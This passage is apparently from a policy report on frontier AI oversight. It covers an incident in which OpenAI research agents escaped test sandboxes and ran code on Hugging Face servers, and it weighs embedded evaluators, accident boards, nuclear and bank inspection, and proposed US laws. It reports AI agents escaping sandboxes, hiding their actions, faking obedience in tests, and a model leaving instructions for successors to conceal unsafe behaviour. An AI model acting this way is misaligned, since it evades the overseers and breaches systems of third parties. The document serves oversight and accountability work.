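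California's Attorney General goes further than either report and blames OpenAI's culture. Culture may be a cause, but blaming it explains little without showing how it affected a particular decision. An investigator would need to know who advised against stopping on 27 June, who approved the restart on 7 July, what each of them knew, and whether anyone objected. If staff wanted to stop and managers overruled them to save time, the charge would be well founded, but if nobody passed on what the internal team had seen in May, clearer rules might be enough. OpenAI says it is still reviewing these matters, and the independent investigators had no mandate to examine them.

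### Assigning corrections and verifying them

Every correction needs a person responsible for it, a completion date and a test that it could fail. OpenAI's plan covers security, monitoring, alignment training and incident response. Much of it is specific, including clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. However, under the headings "Changes made", OpenAI lists a good deal of work that it was still developing or expanding. An overseer would have to ask when each change took effect.

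The failed repair in July suggests that testers should do more than retry the old attack, which shows only whether that one route is closed. They should also give capable agents unsolvable tasks in the repaired environment, with plenty of time, and see whether the agents find a new way out. For training, the developer could compare the rate of probing at each checkpoint with the rate in the earlier run. To test the new escalation rules, an overseer could plant a fake warning and measure how long it takes to reach someone with authority to stop the work. Someone outside the team that made the repair should judge the results.

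### Causes that no single company can see

Anthropic, Meta and Google have each disclosed that models under test reached real systems because somebody had misconfigured the test. A company investigating only its own incident will usually find the wrong setting, correct it and end the investigation. A regulator should first ask who built and ran the test environments, because developers share outside testers and the same tester could be behind incidents at several companies.

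UK AISI and the testing company Irregular both work with several developers. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI has said other incidents involving these two organisations were separate from the Hugging Face attack. Even if the events were separate, they could share a cause with failures at other companies, such as a template that leaves internet access on by default.

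Suppose three companies each run 100 tests a year, and the same outside firm builds five of the tests at each company. One test at each company is misconfigured, and in all three cases the outside firm built it. At a single company, this would happen by chance 5 per cent of the time, so its investigators could reasonably treat it as a one-off mistake. It would happen by chance at all three only once in 8,000 times (0.05³), so someone with all three sets of records would immediately suspect the outside firm.

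The companies are competitors, so they have little reason to share details of their failures. The testing firm might see the pattern, but reporting it would mean admitting its own mistake and perhaps breaching its contracts. An outside body that receives reports from every developer is better placed to find and report the pattern. The reports would need a common format that includes the name of the testing partner, the source of the environment and the settings that failed.

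METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that companies will give one outside body some of this access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot covering one month. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by escaping a sandbox or hiding what they had done. METR could examine incidents across companies because all four had volunteered, but a company with an embarrassing fault could decline next time.

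### Accident boards as a model

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It can subpoena documents and testimony, but it cannot fine anyone or change the rules, and nobody has to adopt its recommendations. American law also bars using the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

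Engineers can therefore speak more frankly, while regulators and victims can still bring cases using other evidence. An AI board could work the same way alongside a case like California's. The board would investigate why the warnings of May and June had no effect, and a court would decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The NTSB also relies on expertise from the companies it investigates. Manufacturers and airlines contribute engineers, but not lawyers, and the board writes the findings. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI chose the investigators, agreed the scope with them, supplied the data and could remove anything that was not public. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing. Investigators with a legal right to enter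 would not have to worry about discouraging invitations.

An AI board would have to work faster than the NTSB, which often takes a year or more to publish a final report. By then a developer might have replaced the model twice. METR thinks a full inquiry into an AI incident could take weeks or months, with a narrower first report to establish the basic facts. The board would also need a secure place to run dangerous models, and staff who can understand them but haven't recently worked for the company under investigation.

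### Inquiry after a breach or standing review

An inquiry after a breach takes less of reviewers' time than a standing team would, because it happens only when there is something serious to investigate. The three independent investigators spent at most 18 working days between them at OpenAI. A standing team of four, each working 220 days a year, would spend 880 days, about 49 times as many. The team would also see more trade secrets and might become so used to the company's habits that it stopped questioning them.

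But the harm from waiting includes the breach. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI then had to rebuild systems, pause training and pay for an expensive investigation. A reviewer who learned in late May that agents were reaching the internet would have had more than six weeks to ask why.

That reviewer could easily have missed serious misconduct. If it appeared in one transcript in 10,000, a reviewer reading 500 a week would have only about a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one case in six weeks. Standing review would therefore need automatic monitors to search the transcripts and a requirement that staff report observations like the one in May. Even these measures might not have been enough, because OpenAI's responders saw the message board on 27 June and did not think it serious enough to stop the tests.

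Some advocates of standing review see a precedent in nuclear power. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* points out that the United States gave an independent body the power to inspect reactors without waiting for a meltdown. The organisations that could do such work for AI now have more money. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, partly for investigating incidents.

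The most efficient arrangement is probably to have a small standing team review near misses, and to hold a full inquiry whenever an agent enters someone else's system or disables its own monitoring. The team would group near misses by suspected cause and ask for a correction when a cause appeared a second time. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to explain, before it restarted the tests on 7 July, why its agents kept reaching the internet.

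## Continuous review by evaluators inside the company

A small standing team can question a restart only if it hears about it in time. This is the main argument for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a developer and have access to its internal systems, records or staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised in September 2026 to admit them, and OpenAI announced its first agreements two months later. Those agreements give outsiders far more access than a few days with a finished model, but much less than OpenAI had promised.

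### What an embedded evaluator does

An evaluator starts by choosing a claim about the program that evidence could contradict. "The model is safe" is too vague to test. Apollo Research has agreed to examine four narrower claims at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes. They all concern subversion, a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. In an example from OpenAI's own research, mentioned by UA.News, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for future versions of itself, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

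The first column below paraphrases Apollo's claims. The other two give examples of relevant evidence and are not Apollo's plan.

| Claim | Where to look | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training tasks, rewards and transcripts | High scores for attempts that switched off a check |
| Demanding tests do not provoke subversion | Staged situations, run on several checkpoints | A model that tampers with its successor's training data when it gets the chance |
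| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Session transcripts and monitor flags | A session in which the model hid its actions |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Written reasoning, compared with actions | Subversive actions that nothing in the reasoning explains |

The first three claims depend partly on the fourth. If a model can plan subversion without writing anything suspicious, clean transcripts are weak evidence that it isn't doing so. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. If the report on training incentives comes out first, its conclusions will be provisional.

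Next, the evaluator samples checkpoints to find when a behavior became common. In the invented 50-day RL stage from the discussion of safety cases, suppose the developer saved a checkpoint every day, and the model rarely reasons about its grader on day 1 but does so constantly by day 50. The evaluator first tests the checkpoint from day 25. If the habit is already common by then, the next test is around day 13, and if not, around day 38. Six tests are enough to find the day on which it became common. The evaluator then needs only that day's one million training records instead of all 50 million.

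Apollo Research recommends such narrow slices for early collaborations because they expose little of the developer's work. It also suggests practising on an old training run, because its secrets have lost much of their value. Halving the interval fails if a behaviour appears mid-run and then disappears, because neither the first nor the last checkpoint shows it. An evaluator who suspects this should first test checkpoints from about every fifth day of the run.

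A developer can run an outside evaluator's fixed set of tests and return the results, or it can let the evaluator query the checkpoints directly. Apollo thinks developers should start on the fixed tests right away. Direct access is more useful because the evaluator can follow up on a strange answer.

Evaluators can use training records to check whether a model that fakes obedience in a staged test ever did so in training, which checkpoint tests cannot show. If the records show that it did and received high scores, training was strengthening the habit.

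No evaluator can read all these records. Someone who reads 3,000 chosen at random and finds no subversion can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. A run that produces a million records a day could still contain up to 1,000 cases a day. Evaluators therefore use AI to search the rest, but the AI makes mistakes too. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three independent investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that his AI analysts' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). People have to check a sample of what the AI dismissed as well as what it flagged.

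Staff can explain what the records leave out, such as why the team replaced a grader. The developer's decision log shows how often the team trained away a warning sign, though Apollo concedes that nobody knows how many times is too many. Apollo expects developers to share this log more readily than their training data.

The evaluator can test a suspected cause with a short retraining experiment. The evaluator then reports the results to the developer, urgently if they reveal an open security hole, and later includes them in a public report. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from an AI policy research organisation, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo points out that reviewers can work while training continues, so they need not delay a release the way testing the final model does.

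### A three-week trial at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research tried this kind of access at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to CNA, the researchers could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises.

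The two researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, so readers cannot tell whether a subject is missing because the researchers found nothing or because OpenAI cut it. Both organisations said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

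OpenAI was expanding its monitoring during the exercise, but the researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings were partly out of date by the time they left. METR had run a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year, with one staff member. Short visits can uncover faults, but someone has to return to check whether the repairs work and whether newer parts of the system have other faults.

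### The September pledges and the November agreements

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic says its evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, and Altman promised "employee-like access". Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic's evaluators could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Amodei said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

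On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that investigates how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses the calculations inside them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the four organisations' roles, and some of the assessors have published their own terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can see | What it can publish |
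|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: six people for four months | The four claims about subversion | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Two reports, after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| METR | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
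| Transluce: six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety-case documents | Findings on released models only, after redaction |
| Goodfire | The model's internal workings during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

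METR may set its own priorities within the selected run, and has preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitors again. Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to debug and improve models. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that Goodfire turned down a possible takeover by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which at least suggests it values its independence.

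These agreements let outsiders do much more work than before. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will spend a combined 500 or so working days at OpenAI, compared with at most 18 for the Hugging Face investigators. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

He also concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge, and Transluce agrees about its own agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. METR had proposed in October that evaluators should ideally be able to use the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed.

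The time limits also leave parts of a training program unreviewed. Apollo's four months could cover most of the invented training run, with its 56 days of pretraining and 50 of RL, if they began on the right day. They would not cover the planning beforehand or the months of internal use and updates afterwards. Transluce's six weeks would not cover either training stage in full. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. So far, OpenAI has agreed to a set of long visits, some of which may lead to continuous review.

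### Staff, secrets and the right to publish

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. So an engineer who had noticed agents reaching the internet in May, but whom OpenAI had not selected, could not have told Apollo in confidence.

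Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This is a strong objection because evaluators learn from chat what staff found worrying before anyone wrote an official account of it. In the Hugging Face case, one of the main open questions is still who knew what in May and June.

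OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with pilots, but it does not justify their narrow scope, since OpenAI had a more ambitious proposal from METR.

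Confidentiality is a stronger reason to restrict evaluators' access. Reuters reports that the companies fear evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. Apollo divides these secrets into two kinds. Training data and the model's written reasoning are valuable to a competitor mainly in bulk, so a developer can have evaluators analyse them on its own machines and limit how much data leaves. An improvement to a training algorithm may be short enough to remember, so network controls cannot protect it, and developers usually rely on a confidentiality agreement. Internal chat presumably contains many secrets of this second kind, which makes OpenAI's reluctance easier to understand. As a compromise, evaluators could search the chat for a named incident, and someone outside the team concerned could remove technical secrets before the evaluators read the messages.

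Evaluators have security problems of their own. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Apollo responds to the general worry about security by saying that financial auditors, chip factories and security firms already handle the secrets of competing clients.

Some protections the companies have discussed would weaken the evaluation. Reuters mentions company staff watching the evaluators as they work, which would make it hard for an employee to speak frankly. Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks but make it harder to notice a fault that several companies share, such as a badly configured test from the same supplier.

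As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it seeks only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators may disclose major redactions.

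Under Apollo's terms, which follow this pattern, OpenAI may withhold or redact material for reasons such as security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". This is an improvement on the METR and Redwood pilot, in which METR and Redwood had no such right over redactions.

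Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager overruled a request to stop a run. If Apollo cannot find the request in the records and OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits the report's conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it also gives the company control over whether facts that nobody wrote down are published.

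Transluce accepted a heavier restriction. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. An internal research model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack, the worst known incident, so under these terms the public could learn nothing from Transluce about that kind of model. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can appeal to that committee if it disagrees with the company about access or redactions. The committee sits above the company's management and so has a chance to act, but it is still part of the OpenAI group.

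### Payment and fear of retaliation

In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, summed up the difficulty by asking who will pay for this work. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide equipment and a workspace. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments either, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access and let it use their models for free.

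An evaluator that refuses money avoids the most obvious conflict of interest but still depends on the company for its next invitation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The Hugging Face investigators acknowledged that concern about deterring future invitations had influenced their editing.

Evaluators may also hold shares in a developer or hope to work for it. Apollo Research bars anyone it considers to have a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds for rejecting someone, but a company could use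 them to exclude a critic. It would help if the evaluator could publish how many people the company rejected and the grounds it gave.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He later called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

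The public evidence does not settle who is right about the dismissals. Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, an employee who saw three safety colleagues lose their jobs may hesitate to volunteer a concern to Apollo. A written list of what staff may tell evaluators, with a promise not to punish them for it, would reduce the uncertainty. Evaluators had already asked for protection from retaliation in a public letter in September, along with broad access and independent control of their findings. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter.

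### What the other developers have done

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, and that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation. The two already run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. The evaluators' letter argues against this kind of arrangement, because an embedded evaluator with other significant business at the company has more to lose from an unwelcome finding. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. When Reuters reported on the plans in October, Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

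METR has reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on automated research. It is also investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models entered outside organisations' systems. Reviewing a risk report mostly means testing the company's written argument, which can expose a bad inference, but the company has already chosen which topics the report covers.

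Google and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, took part in METR's pilot in February and March 2026. According to METR, each company shared its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. Each also approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model, which would bring it closer to continuous review. xAI has given METR access to models and free use of them for some of its assessments.

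Since September, Google, Meta and xAI have signed the voluntary White House Accord, which includes independent evaluation but does not specify how evaluators should work. None appears to have announced an embedded team like those at OpenAI. If so, the companies most criticized for weak terms are the only ones that have published terms.

### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

The United States has placed government inspectors inside large banks and nuclear power stations for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employs resident inspectors, who have offices at the power station and watch its daily operation. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, part of the Treasury, examines national banks and has teams on site at the largest ones.

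| | Nuclear resident inspectors | Examiners at the largest national banks | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to enter and see records | Federal regulation | Federal law, including power to question staff under oath | Contract |
| Power behind a finding | The NRC can fine the operator or suspend its licence | The regulator can issue orders, fine the bank and remove its officers | Public report and appeal to a board committee |
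| Rotation | Normally at most seven years at one plant | Lead examiners normally move after about five years | Visits of weeks or months |
| Funding | Mostly fees that operators must pay the NRC | Fees that banks must pay the regulator | Nonprofits' own money in some cases, with computing from OpenAI |
| People on site | Traditionally at least two per plant | Dozens | Six from Apollo |
| Publication | Regular public inspection reports | Reports stay confidential | Public reports, after redaction |

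American nuclear law already sets the standard that Altman promised. The NRC's regulations entitle a resident inspector to immediate and unfettered access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the usual rules for security and safety. The operator may not warn staff that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks it to. It must provide free office space, and it may not punish a worker for reporting a safety concern to the NRC. It would be illegal for a power station's operator to impose a list of approved contacts like Apollo's on an inspector.

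Two resident inspectors can do useful work at a plant with hundreds of employees because specialists from the NRC's regional offices also visit to examine subjects such as fire protection, and because the plant changes slowly. An AI company changes its models and training code all the time, so two people would fall behind much sooner. Banks may therefore be a closer comparison, and that comparison supports Krell's doubts about six-person teams.

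Having many evaluators inside a company does not guarantee that they will catch problems. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office. Press reports at the time said that roughly 110 federal examiners worked inside the bank, but none were assigned to that office. The regulators had the power to look elsewhere in the bank and did not use it. An evaluator who can see only the models and periods that an AI developer has selected could miss problems in the same way, but lacks the power to look elsewhere.

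Rotation deals with a slower problem, usually called capture, in which inspectors come to share the outlook of the people they inspect. They may like their hosts or hope for a job with them. American law bars a bank's senior examiner from working for that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. A seven-year posting would be far too long at an AI company, because it would span many generations of models and probably several reorganisations. But in a very short posting, an evaluator would have little time left after the months needed to learn the company's systems. Replacing a third of the team every six months would give each evaluator 18 months and always leave some who know the history.

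### What a private contract can copy

A contract can copy the access rule almost word for word. It can set a minimum number of evaluators, a rotation schedule and a cooling-off period, and bar the company from retaliating against staff who talk to the evaluators. It can also require quarterly reports and list the only permitted grounds for redaction. None of these terms requires a new law, and OpenAI's agreements already include some of them.

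The NRC's fee arrangement is harder to copy. Operators pay the NRC just as Anthropic will pay Accenture, but an operator cannot switch to a friendlier regulator or stop paying after a bad report. Developers could partly reproduce this arrangement with a common fund. If five developers together employed 20 evaluators at $500,000 each per year, the total would be $10 million. Each developer would pay $2 million, about 1 per cent of what Anthropic expects to invest in AI safety each year. If somebody outside the companies assigned the evaluators and the companies committed their money for several years, no developer could punish a critical report by withholding the next year's fee.

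An evaluator working under a contract cannot compel cooperation on its own. A court can award damages or order a party to keep its promise, but this takes time, and a nonprofit would hesitate to sue the company it depends on for access. The evaluator also cannot put employees under oath or demand records from a supplier that never signed the contract. The company can also decline to renew. A long notice period and a duty to explain publicly why the arrangement ended would make leaving more embarrassing but would not prevent it.

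A developer could agree in advance to pause a run when evaluators report certain findings. OpenAI already gives some of its leaders a veto, so the idea is workable inside a company. Such an agreement would be most valuable if the evaluators could trigger the pause themselves and management had to justify restarting.

### A checklist for any arrangement

Readers can use the questions below to judge an announcement of embedded evaluation. None of the November agreements whose terms are public would do well on every question. If an announcement leaves a question unanswered, it is safest to assume the weaker answer until the terms are public.

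| Question | Good answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluators? | An outside body, or the evaluating organisation, with published grounds for any rejection | The company, without giving reasons |
| Who chooses what they examine? | The evaluators, who can follow a lead into another team or model | The company, in advance |
| Which models can they study? | All frontier models, including those in training and those used only internally | The model about to go on sale |
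| Which records can they see? | Checkpoints, training data, transcripts, decision logs and relevant internal messages | Documents that the company prepared for them |
| Whom can they interview? | Anyone, in private, with protection from retaliation | Approved staff, with a company observer |
| How long do they stay? | From planning until after release, with a return visit to test repairs | A few weeks at a fixed point |
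| Are there enough of them? | Enough to check the AI tools that search the records | One or two people for the whole company |
| Who pays, and what other business do they have? | A fund the company does not control, with no other significant business | The company directly, alongside larger contracts |
| What can they publish? | Their conclusions, with redactions limited to stated grounds and visible to readers | A summary that the company approves |
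| What happens after a serious finding? | A named person must act by a deadline, and the evaluators check the result | The company considers the advice |
| Can the company end the arrangement? | Only after long notice and a public explanation | At any time, without comment |

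## Which institution should do the work

Embedded evaluators see only what a company agrees to show them, for as long as it lets them stay. Only a body with legal powers can make that access compulsory. Governments could assign oversight to security agencies, a civilian regulator, licensed private assessors or an industry body, or leave more of it to the courts. The US federal government has so far relied mainly on its security agencies.

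### Security agencies

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires several agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect government networks, decides which models are capable enough to qualify. Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to selected partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

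A developer can also ask the government to assess a model still under development, but no agency can require access to one. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing either. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called it an important step. The tests cover only hacking, so they could miss a model that fools its graders but is mediocre at cyberattacks.

In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force of existing officials ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the task force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do, so its report is due in February 2027. Its charter also covers whether the law should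 require companies to report breaches to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The task force first met on 15 October and set up three committees. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, leads the one on incident reporting, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), leads the one on law enforcement. Clayton says in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The task force has no power to inspect a company or stop a training run.

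The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would go much further. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to supply code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million a day.

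Within 360 days, the Energy Department would have to propose a permanent oversight system, including continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud use. It would also have to develop options for government control, possibly including nationalisation, in case its tests suggested superintelligence was likely. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill's ban applies to release, so it apparently would not stop a company from training a dangerous model.

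Security agencies are well suited to some of this work. A tester needs to know how to build a nuclear weapon to find out whether a model could help someone build one, and few people without a security clearance know how. The Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear warheads and run some of the world's fastest computers. Security agencies also have long experience protecting things that foreign spies want, which now include model weights.

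The administration can also act quickly, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, trace the episode to Amazon's chief executive, who reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) in Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused because he thought the flaw was too narrow to justify withdrawing the models, and the administration imposed export controls. Anthropic could not block only foreign users, so it withdrew both models worldwide. The Commerce Department fully lifted the controls about two weeks later, on 30 June. By then Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak.

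The administration had effectively taken two models off the market without any law on AI, but nobody outside it could tell what standard it was applying. Officials at first demanded a guarantee that no one could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's own AI plan, complained that its approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". Ball had an interest because he was about to join OpenAI, but four members of Congress from both parties also demanded to know the legal basis.

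Classified tests make this problem harder to solve because outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats two companies alike. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies were commenting on the administration's draft standards in July while the public could not read them.

Security agencies also want to use the models. The NSA reportedly has access to Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability prompted much of the concern. Under a June memorandum, agencies are to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly limit lawful government use. An agency that depends on a model has a reason to keep it running. Companies in dispute with the Pentagon also have reason not to share sensitive information with it. Clayton's stated mission is to keep America ahead in AI, and he has said that "the risk of not being first is high". If an evaluator found a fault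 that would take three months to repair, Clayton would have to weigh repairing it against the risk of losing that lead.

### A civilian regulator

The European Commission's AI Office does not use frontier models for espionage or war. Since August, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. As a last resort, it can restrict a model on the European market or have it withdrawn. It can also fine companies, including American ones that sell in Europe.

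By the end of November, the Commission had held these powers for less than four months, too short to judge them by results. Its scientific panel had barely started work.

The Commission's distance from the American companies is a more lasting difficulty. It can make a company choose between complying and losing European customers, which is strong pressure if the company wants to sell the model but weaker if the model is for research and stays in California. The Commission has no inspectors permanently based inside the American companies, so it would usually learn about trouble in a training run from the developer. It also has no weapons laboratories and would need help from national governments to test for some of the worst dangers.

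### Licensed private assessors

A bill in the US House of Representatives would combine a small government office with private assessors who follow the largest developers continuously. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license the assessors. A company's duties would grow with its size, and each group would also have the duties of the smaller ones:

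| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over three years | Register; publish a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; summarise risks from internal use every quarter |
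| Very large | The same test with $5 billion and $10 billion | Hire a licensed assessor for continuing review |

Counting spending as well as revenue partly deals with the start-up problem. A company with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would count as large under this bill, but its revenue would fall far below California's $500 million threshold.

The assessors would have much stronger rights than OpenAI's current evaluators. A very large developer would have to give them timely access to the staff, systems and unredacted records they reasonably need, including those concerning internal models. At least every six months, they would report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften the reports first. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any point, for instance after an incident.

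Assessors would apply a weaker standard, judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an assessor estimates a 1 per cent chance of an accident costing $50 billion, an expected loss of $500 million. A model expected to bring $1 billion in benefits would pass, and its developer would probably supply the estimate of benefits. Most of the people who would bear the loss would have no say in the decision.

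The developer would also choose its assessor, which would give assessors a commercial reason to be lenient. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if models it approved prove unsafe, unless the assessor had warned the developer and recommended an adequate fix. The bill would also protect assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which may attract more people to the work but would remove another reason to be careful.

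To register, a large developer would give the government its addresses, owners and contact details, but not the purpose, planned compute or expected capabilities of any training program. The government would therefore have no baseline. A developer that failed to register would pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a company spending billions could easily afford.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill defines the Under Secretary and lists many duties but sets no budget for the office beyond registration fees. The critique adds that the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold, but only Congress could lower it to account for more efficient training.

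### The proposed power to halt training

The FRONTIER Act's most important provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must be present or impending, and the Act uses the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as California's SB 53.

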